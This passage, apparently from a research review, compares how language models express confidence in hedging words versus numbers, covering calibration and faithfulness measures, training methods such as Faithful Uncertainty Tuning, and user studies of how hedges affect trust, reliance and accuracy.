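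Here a and b are the numbers of wrong and right answers with a weakener, and c and d are the numbers of wrong and right answers with a strengthener. Y is 1 for perfect use, 0 for no relationship, and −1 for exactly reversed use. For example, with a = 30, b = 20, c = 10 and d = 40, Y is (34.6 − 14.1) / (34.6 + 14.1), or about 0.42.

Across Ulmer and colleagues' tests, the match between words and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the numbers reached 0.44. These figures don't show which form is better, because the two scores have different scales and cover different answers. A model might write numbers mainly when its confidence is high. Yule's Y, the score for words, also doesn't measure degrees of confidence. Ulmer and colleagues classify both "likely" and "undoubtedly" as strengtheners, so a wrong answer with either word counts the same.

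In the experiment, models answered the same questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a parent answering a child. Changing the role could greatly change how well a model's words and numbers matched its accuracy, so a comparison based on one prompt may not hold in another kind of conversation.

### Phrases from a fixed list

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang retested Tian and colleagues' phrase prompt on newer models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini) and compared it with three prompts that asked for numbers. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (problems that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a text). The models reasoned step by step under every prompt. The phrases and their values came from a list in an earlier study.

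| What the model wrote | AUROC, one reply | ECE, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A likelihood phrase | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.146 |
| One number | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Two guesses with a number each | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Several guesses with numbers that sum to 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

Phrases came last on both measures. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of mapping phrases to numbers. Their result applies to phrases from a fixed list, which work more like labels than like hedges in ordinary sentences.

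The fairest comparison in the table is between the phrase and the single number, because the other two prompts also make the model consider alternatives. These two differ by only 0.024 in AUROC, about half the 0.049 gap between the single number and the best numeric prompt. A model could also attach a phrase to each alternative, as in "probably Paris, possibly London", but Wang and Zhang did not test this.

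The results again differ between stronger and weaker models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini did better with a single number than with a phrase on all three question sets, in both AUROC and ECE. When the two Qwen3 models were tested on the same three sets, numbers and phrases each had the higher AUROC in three of the six cases, and phrases had the lower ECE in four.

Averaging five replies improved AUROC by about 0.09 for both phrases and single numbers. A developer who can sample five replies would therefore gain much more from sampling than from switching between these two forms. But sampling can make calibration worse when a model is almost always right. On CoQA, where GPT-5 mini was about 95% accurate, sampling raised ECE from 0.01 to 0.11 for single numbers and from 0.05 to 0.10 for phrases, probably because a few inconsistent replies pulled average confidence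 well below accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The table counts the model–dataset combinations in which each form did better. For Wang and Zhang, it compares phrases with single numbers from one reply.

| Study | Task | Prompt | How hedges got a score | Lower ECE | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, May 2025, models below 45% accuracy | Multiple choice | One prompt for both forms, hedges in the explanation | Large model as judge | Hedges | Hedges |
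| The same study, models above 75% accuracy | Multiple choice | The same | The same | About even | About even |
| Tao and colleagues, September 2025 | SimpleQA | Separate prompts, no instruction to hedge | Trained mapper | Numbers, 6 of 10 | Numbers, 9 of 10 |
| The same study | SimpleQA | Separate prompts, told to hedge | Trained mapper | Hedges, 7 of 10 | About even |
| The same study | NQ-Open and PopQA | Separate prompts, told to hedge | Trained mapper | Hedges, 6 of 6 | Numbers, 5 of 6 |
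| Ulmer and colleagues | Trivia in role-plays | Model chose the form | Counts of strengtheners and weakeners | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Wang and Zhang | Trivia, combined facts, conversations | Separate prompts, phrase from a list | Fixed table | Numbers, 8 of 12 | Numbers, 9 of 12 |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in model strength. In the May experiment, the AUROC of written numbers rose from about 0.5 in the weakest models to between 0.75 and 0.79 in many of the strongest. The AUROC of hedges stayed near 0.75 throughout, though the judge raised it for the weaker models. An average over 80 models therefore depends on how many weak ones it includes. Strong models are the better guide to current chatbots, although even the June 2026 study used models released in 2025.

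The ECE results conflict mainly because of the scoring method. A mapper that gives unhedged statements only a moderate confidence score makes overconfident models look better calibrated. AUROC is less sensitive to such choices, so it is better for comparing hedges with numbers. It can still mislead if the judge can detect wrong answers or if refusals count as answers with zero confidence.

How well hedges compare with numbers also depends on the questions, even when the model, prompts and mapper stay the same. GPT-5 mini's instructed hedges matched its numbers in AUROC on SimpleQA but scored about 0.13 lower on NQ-Open and PopQA. Refusals are a plausible reason for the difference, since they can separate many errors from correct answers whether the model uses hedges or numbers for the questions it does answer.

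Instructions affect hedges more than numbers. In the September experiment, numbers had the higher AUROC in nine of ten models under the plain prompt, but in only five when the models were told to hedge. Comparing default hedges with requested numbers shows what users would see in each case, but it is not a fair test of words against numbers, because only the numbers were requested.

A cleaner experiment would fix the answers, then ask the model in separate conversations for a hedge and a number about each one. The scorer would see the hedge but not the claim. The experimenters would report refusals separately and refit the conversion from each form to a probability on other answers from the same model, so that neither form benefited from a favorable conversion table. Any remaining difference in AUROC would come from the words and numbers themselves.

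## Whether a model uses the same hedge for the same confidence

A hedge can predict errors poorly either because the model is sure of something false or because its words don't match how sure it is. Tests of faithfulness measure only that mismatch, regardless of whether the answer is true.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The 2024 test by Yona and colleagues begins by splitting an answer into assertions. In their example, a model asked about Barack Obama calls him an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The politician claim is flat and the date is hedged. Suppose a judge model gives the date a decisiveness of 0.55. If three of the 20 sampled answers name a different year, the intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.85. The gap is 0.30, which means the model hedged more than its own consistency warranted. If the flat claim has a decisiveness of 1 and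 no sample contradicts it, its gap is 0, and the answer scores

faithfulness = 1 − (0 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.85

If the answer had nine such flat claims instead of one, the same mismatch about the date would give a score of 0.97. A long answer can therefore score well while misstating the model's confidence in the one claim that matters. Yona and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using short factual questions.

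The study covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini. Under a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and all scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 that a model gets by always sounding certain. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered Gemini Ultra's PopQA score to 0.53, although it helped GPT-4. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and they didn't hedge some that changed from sample to sample.

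### Prompting for faithful hedges

In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets, with up to 1,000 questions from each dataset. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. The wording of the instruction to hedge made little difference. None of the twelve more elaborate strategies, which included role-play, worked examples and the promise of a reward, raised any model's average by more than 0.08.

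The lowest scores are partly due to how the measure is calculated. Both papers use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which averages scores over ten bins of intrinsic confidence. Each score falls as the gap widens between the model's intrinsic confidence and the confidence its wording conveys. At an intrinsic confidence of c, the largest possible gap is the larger of c and 1 − c. If every bin contains answers, these largest gaps average about 0.75, so even a model that always chose the worst possible wording would score about 0.25. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model has to say whether a text contains a fabrication, and several other scores were below 0.2. Some bins must have been empty in these cases, so the usual baseline of 0.5 does not apply to these scores. Leaving out HaluEval raises Gemini's average with the best prompts from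 0.61 to 0.67.

The judge also changed between the two papers. Liu and colleagues took 300 answers with known hedges and compared the judge's scores with human ratings of those hedges. The correlation was 0.67 for their own scoring setup and 0.21 for the 2024 one. Yona and colleagues had checked only the average score for each hedge, which can match human ratings even when the scores for individual answers vary widely.

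Liu and colleagues' remedy is a system instruction, which the model receives before the user's question. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 versions. Each told the model that it had high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it was good at noticing its own uncertainty, and gave examples of hedging phrases. Across 14 models, these instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30 over the plain prompt and up to 0.24 over a basic instruction to hedge, while accuracy stayed about the same. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons.

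A control experiment on PopQA separated the examples from the talk of metacognition. The ranges below cover the prompts written by the two models.

| Model | Basic instruction | Hedging examples only | Examples and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

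The examples alone produced about half of the gain in Gemini and about three quarters in Llama. Telling a model that it is self-aware helped, but less than showing it examples of how to hedge.

None of these scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model could reach by conveying 50% confidence every time. Part of the gain may therefore come from hedging more answers moderately, without getting better at identifying which ones are doubtful. Liu and Cohan later found a sign of this when they tried a similar metacognitive prompt on four models. In all four, the differences in intrinsic confidence between hedges shrank. Their measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3-32B. The answers may have sounded more appropriate to a human reader, but the choice of hedge carried less information about the model's certainty.

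### A code of the model's own

The scores so far are based on how people interpret hedges. A model could score poorly on them and still use hedges consistently. Suppose it writes "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence is about 80%. People read "perhaps" as roughly 50%, so the model would score only 0.70, but anyone who knew what it meant by "perhaps" could correct for the difference. The correction is useful only if the model also uses "perhaps" for about 80% confidence on new questions.

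*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tests this with the measure described earlier, the share of correct answers among those that contain a given hedge. Its example is "fairly certain" in GPT-4o's answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. If 20 of 31 such answers are right, the measure for "fairly certain" is 65%. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 81%. The paper's comparisons between hedges include any that occur at least ten times.

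The experiment covered seven models and seven datasets, from school maths to law. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.08 when the hedge values came from other questions in the same dataset, and 0.18 when they came from a different dataset. The values mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. A hedge that carried no information would follow overall accuracy perfectly, because answers with the hedge would be right as often as those without it.

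The order of the hedges also varied between datasets. Rank agreement between datasets, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, averaged 0.21 and reached 0.37 in the best model, Qwen2.5-32B. More accurate models tended to order the hedges more consistently, but the pattern is loose and based on only seven models.

A difference in accuracy between topics does not prove that a model uses the same hedge for different levels of confidence. Suppose a model writes "probably" only when its intrinsic confidence is 70%, but it has learned many falsehoods about medicine. Its "probably" answers might be right 70% of the time on general knowledge and 50% of the time on medical questions.

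Liu and Cohan removed this ambiguity by replacing accuracy with intrinsic confidence. They told 13 models to hedge their answers to questions from 11 datasets, using at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge they then averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained it. Sentences without a hedge formed a category of their own. These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B:

| Hedge | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (fabrications) | WNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ (school science) |
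|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence when it uses a hedge often depends more on the task than on the word. Qwen3-32B was more certain when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure film. Its confidence varied by 16 points across the six hedges within PopQA, but by 38 points between SimpleQA and SciQ for "probably" alone. A reader who knows how hard the questions are for this model could partly adjust for the task, but most users don't know that.

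Liu and Cohan tested how well the averages carry over to new sentences. For each hedge, they took its average from one set of questions and measured how far single sentences with that hedge in another set differed from it. The table lists this error within a dataset and across datasets, and then the rank agreement between datasets with and without the unhedged sentences:

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Rank agreement, all sentences | Rank agreement, hedged sentences only |
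|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
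| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A program that learned how confident GPT-5 was when it used each hedge on one task would misjudge its intrinsic confidence by an average of 26 points on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low errors are weaker evidence of consistent hedging than they seem, because its average confidence was nearly the same for every hedge. If a model's confidence is high almost everywhere, the average for any hedge will be close to the model's confidence in almost any sentence.

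### Hedging at all against choosing a hedge

The last two columns of the table show that much of the apparent order comes from the unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, removing them lowers rank agreement from 0.88 to 0.27. The six hedges in the earlier table show how this can happen. Their rank agreement between PopQA and SimpleQA is only 0.09. If unhedged sentences ranked first on both datasets, adding them as a seventh category would raise the agreement to 0.43 without making the order of the hedges any more stable.

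The drop means that most of these models were reliably more certain when they did not hedge, but the order of their hedges by confidence was not consistent across tasks. On a new task, a user can learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it uses "probably" or "presumably". The exceptions are Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose rank agreement did not fall.

However, rank agreement overstates the inconsistency because it ignores the size of the differences. No hedge in the earlier table moves by more than eight points between PopQA and SimpleQA, yet these small shifts scramble the order. The broad distinctions are more stable. "Possibly" has the lowest average of the six hedges, or ties for it, on nine of the 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan also found several separate clusters of values in the larger models, which suggests a few coarse levels of confidence with near-synonyms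 at each level.

Some of the noise comes from deciding what counts as a hedge. One of GPT-5's answers states that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the analysis treats "often" as a hedge with an average confidence of 0.89. But "often" here describes how frequently this is true of colder oceans, not how sure the model is.

### What agreement between samples measures

All the faithfulness scores depend on agreement between sampled answers, which is an imperfect measure of certainty. If a model would agree with an answer 70% of the time in the long run, chance alone will make the estimate from 20 samples miss that figure by about eight points on average. A perfectly faithful model would therefore score about 0.93 instead of 1. Sampling noise could account for a good part of the within-task errors in the table above, but it explains much less of the errors across tasks.

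The treatment of missing details also matters. Yona and colleagues subtract only contradictions. Liu and colleagues, and later Liu and Cohan, also subtract half a point for each sample that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Suppose a model mentions a politician's birthplace in its answer, five of the 20 samples agree and the other 15 leave it out. The 2024 method gives an intrinsic confidence of 1, while the later one gives

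1 − (15 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.625

The model may be quite sure of the birthplace but not mention it every time. Stating it without a hedge would then count as faithful under one method and overconfident under the other.

The same level of agreement can mean different things depending on the question format. A model that guesses between yes and no will agree with itself about half the time, but one that invents a screenwriter for an obscure film may name a different person each time. "Possibly" averaged 0.46 on WNLI, where the answer is yes or no, and 0.50 on PopQA, where many answers are possible. Guessing would produce about the WNLI figure, but the PopQA figure means that one answer came up far more often than chance would suggest. Some of the difference between tasks could therefore come from measuring confidence by agreement rather than from how the model uses hedges.

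The sampling method can distort the estimate too. Liu and colleagues report that they got the extra answers by beam search, which looks for the 20 most probable texts instead of drawing 20 at random. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 3%, random draws will nearly always be "yes", but a list of the most probable texts can include several versions of "no". Random draws also depend on an arbitrary setting called temperature. When it is close to zero, the model almost always picks its most probable next token, so nearly every answer looks certain.

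Liu and colleagues chose sampling because it matched decisiveness more closely, so their faithfulness scores are probably somewhat high. This makes their negative results more convincing but the absolute scores less so.

These objections weaken the exact figures more than the finding that hedge values shift between tasks. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* also found shifts, using accuracy instead of agreement between sampled answers. The two measures have different flaws, since accuracy depends on how many falsehoods a model has learned and agreement depends on how the experimenters sample.

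### Whether numbers keep their meaning better

Unlike "probably," a written 70% has a fixed meaning, but a model could still write it at different levels of certainty on different tasks. A direct test would repeat Liu and Cohan's analysis with numbers. It would average the model's intrinsic confidence separately for each written value, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, on one task, then check whether those averages hold on another. Existing comparisons of hedges and numbers are less direct.

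*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* also tested written numbers from its seven models. Taken at face value, the numbers had an average ECE of 0.17, slightly better than the 0.18 for hedge values taken from another dataset, and they did better in six of the seven models. Numbers were therefore a little more dependable for a new kind of question with no graded answers. Hedge values fitted on the same dataset did much better, at 0.08, but that comparison is unfair because the experimenters did not refit the numbers. Even so, GPT-4o's numbers had a lower ECE than its fitted hedges (0.076 against 0.086).

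How closely a model's numeric confidence matches its accuracy also varies from task to task. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time on conversations about a supplied text and 20% of the time on SimpleQA. Its calibration errors imply that its average written confidence was about 95% on the conversations and at most 49% on SimpleQA. Its confidence fell on the harder questions, but by less than its accuracy did. The two figures come from different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

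These results show at most a small advantage for numbers over hedging words, and none of them measures whether the same number reflects the same intrinsic confidence across tasks.

### Training a model to match its words to its samples

Prompts leave the model to work out how certain it is while it writes. Eikema and colleagues instead trained models on examples in which the hedge already matched the agreement between samples. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

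1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. For each answer, calculate how many of the others do not contradict it.
3. Look up the hedge for that level of agreement on a fixed scale, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%.
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer, or add a stock phrase such as "It is likely." at the end.
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require correct answers to train on, because it teaches the model to report its own consistency rather than to answer correctly. Preparing the data took about 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

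When the hedge was worked into the sentence, scores on PopQA rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 in three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The stock phrase at the end helped less, with scores of 0.59 to 0.73. In OLMo2 13B, only 50 of 932 answers with worked-in hedges scored below 0.5. The model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the form of the hedge.

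The training also carried over to new questions. OLMo2 13B trained only on PopQA scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.78 on PopQA. All three datasets contain short factual questions, so the result does not show whether the hedges would keep the same values on school science or yes-or-no tasks, where the untrained models' hedges shifted most.

The choice of words mattered little when Eikema and colleagues replaced the whole scale with another that included "doubtful", "maybe" and "good chance". The model scored 0.80 with the new scale. They also changed the examples in the judge's prompt to match it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn whichever scale its trainers choose, but a person who reads the words differently would not get the same benefit.

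They also trained a version that expressed confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two datasets, slightly higher than the hedges on all three. An added layer calculated the number from the model's internal activations, so the model did not write it as digits, and the scorer could use it without interpreting any words. The result suggests that words and numbers can carry nearly the same information when models learn to produce both from the same estimates, but it is weak evidence about the percentages that chatbots write in their replies.

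A hedge that matches the model's confidence can still produce a strange reply. On PopQA, 34% of the answers from the version with worked-in hedges were described as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". In one sample, the reply is that it is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed the film *Two of Us*. The phrase fits an answer that few of the other samples support, but a reader who asked who directed the film learns only that one person probably didn't. "I don't know" would have been clearer, but the scale doesn't include it.

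## How words and numbers change what users believe and do

A statement of confidence can change how likely users think an answer is to be right, whether they rely on it, and how often they end up with the correct answer. A change in one doesn't always change the others. For example, a hedge may make users doubt an answer without helping them find the correct one.

### When doubting an answer helps

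Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts 90% of the answers, regardless of whether they are right, and replaces the rest. Then the chatbot starts putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer, and the user accepts only 60%. If the replacements are guesses that are right 40% of the time, the hedge lowers the number of correct final answers from 67 to 58. If the user looks up the replacements and 90% of them are right, the number rises from 72 to 78.

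| What the chatbot does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct in the end, guessing | Correct in the end, looking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 63 | 27 | 67 | 72 |
| Hedges every answer | 42 | 18 | 58 | 78 |
| Hedges 10 right and 20 wrong answers | 57 | 15 | 68 | 82 |

In the last row, the user accepts 90% of the plain answers and 30% of the hedged ones.

A hedge improves accuracy only if the answers the user finds instead are right more often than the ones it leads the user to reject. When the chatbot hedges everything, the user rejects 30 more answers than before, 21 of which are right, so the replacements must be right more than 70% of the time. When the chatbot hedges mostly wrong answers, the user rejects 18 more than before, six of which are right, so the replacements need to be right just over a third of the time. Selective hedging can therefore help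 even users whose other sources are poor.

### What users think a model knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured belief most directly. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the models' internal confidence did:

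| Model | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this error is hard to generalize because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of each model's confidence fairly evenly, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. The difference in AUROC is stronger evidence because general optimism does not affect it. That difference may be somewhat too large, however, if the calculation gave no credit for ties.

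In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or similar wording. The answers also varied in length, and the medians for GPT-3.5 were 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and nine with only the confidence phrase. People's confidence rose with the strength of the wording and with the length of the text, so a long explanation can counteract a hedge placed in front of it. Longer explanations did not make people better at spotting errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only the confidence phrase.

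The prompts also changed the explanations in the answers, not just the hedges. When told to sound unsure about a physics question, GPT-3.5 added a reason to doubt its correct answer. Some of the drop in users' confidence may therefore come from the weaker argument. Only the answers without an explanation show the effect of the wording alone.

Each question appeared with all three levels of wording, so the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match. In this subset, users' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than the estimates of people who had read ordinary explanations. The lead author's university, UC Irvine (2025), fairly summarized the effect on belief when it announced that uncertainty phrasing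 can help users gauge accuracy.

People's final answers did not improve. Those who worked on the exam questions also chose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The model was right on about 50% of all the questions, so people tended to reject answers that were more likely to be wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the model.

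An exam question also forces people to choose an answer. Outside an experiment, someone who learns that a medical answer is doubtful can postpone a decision or ask a doctor, and a count of correct answers does not measure this benefit. The matched wording was also simulated. Participants saw honest and misleading hedges mixed together, so they could not learn to trust the hedges.

### Relying on an answer or looking it up

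Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of learning in a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's", from a fictional assistant called Marvin, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the openings that expressed certainty and about 10% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of the plain openings, so users seem to infer that a model is sure when it doesn't hedge.

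The hedges had such a large effect partly because participants saw no answer to judge for themselves and could look one up later with no effort.

In three further versions, each with 25 new participants, people saw complete answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong answer lost one, and looking it up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When Marvin sounded certain only about right answers and doubtful only about wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

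In the other two versions, Marvin's wording misled people five times in the first 20 rounds. An underconfident Marvin hedged five right answers, and people made the right choice 66% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 98% afterwards. An overconfident Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers, and people made the right choice 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds. This rose only to 86% afterwards, even though the wording was accurate from round 21 onwards. The false certainty also made the hedges less useful, as people relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in what seems to be the version with accurate wording.

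Early in the overconfident version, people relied on 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the scoring doesn't support that description. If ten of 15 confident answers are right, relying on all of them earns ten points and loses five, and someone who doesn't know the capitals cannot do better. The lasting drop in performance is more convincing evidence of harm.

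The percentages probably overstate how well people do, since Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones. Nobody looked anything up, so the game measured reliance and not the accuracy of final answers. The lasting damage is probably not specific to words. Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for numeric confidence, with users recovering more easily from an underconfident model than from an overconfident one.

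### "I'm not sure" against "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured all three outcomes in one experiment. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The answers to four of the questions were correct. Participants could also follow the links in the answers or search the web.

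One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text stayed the same. The hedged answers were chosen at random, so hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Measure | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
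|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Searched the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

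The "no AI" group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer independently.

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the answers and willingness to use the system, and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these measures. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the system, which is limited support for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that perspective matters. Comparisons within each group even suggest that impersonal hedges lowered agreement more. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with an impersonal hedge and from 79.5% to 73.4% with a first-person hedge, and the second drop was not significant.

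The first-person and impersonal groups differed more clearly when asked why the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). This matches the distinction between uncertainty in the speaker and uncertainty in the world, and could explain why only "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system.

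Even hedges placed at random improved accuracy, because people without AI were more accurate than the AI. They got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web, while the AI got 50% right. Almost anything that made people rely on the AI less was likely to help.

An exploratory analysis shows how the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy. It gives the share of correct final answers separately for questions that the AI got right and wrong:

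| Group | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the net effect on accuracy is

change = (1 − a) × 8.4 − a × 3.0

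First-person hedges placed at random raise users' accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy by about two percentage points and impersonal ones by about nine. These figures are rough because the groups were small and people might react differently to a better system. Still, the gain in this experiment is poor evidence for adding random or routine hedges to a more accurate chatbot.

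Seeing hedges on some answers may also make people more careful with the rest of a system's answers. The group that saw first-person hedges got about 74% of the questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge, compared with 76% when it had one and 64% for the group that never saw a hedge. Chance differences between the groups could also explain part of this gap.

Hedging did not remove the harm from wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people without access to it were right 64.7% of the time, more often than any group that saw its answers.

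### How much doubt to express, and where

How strongly a model expresses doubt can also affect users. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) varied this while 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from an AI. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

When an assistant always sounds moderately unsure, users can't tell from its tone which suggestions to doubt, so the advantage of a medium tone must come from how people treat its advice in general. The benefit is mixed, because this tone also raised trust in the inaccurate assistant. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the AI is weak or the task is hard.

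*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another possible outcome.

In an experiment that this 2026 paper reviews, hedging made people less confident in the answers and led them to accept fewer of them, but it did not improve their accuracy. This matches the second row of the example above, where people's replacements were about as good as the answers they rejected.

The effect of an uncertainty mark also depends on where it appears. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single tokens, on relations within the answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations and on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw marks on relations also clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated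 the marks as a substitute for checking, which is risky if the model assigns high confidence to a false claim.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident users are in their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that average confidence was 5.78 on a seven-point scale both for people who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and for people who read none. The AI's level of certainty had a small effect. Without an explanation, average confidence was 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

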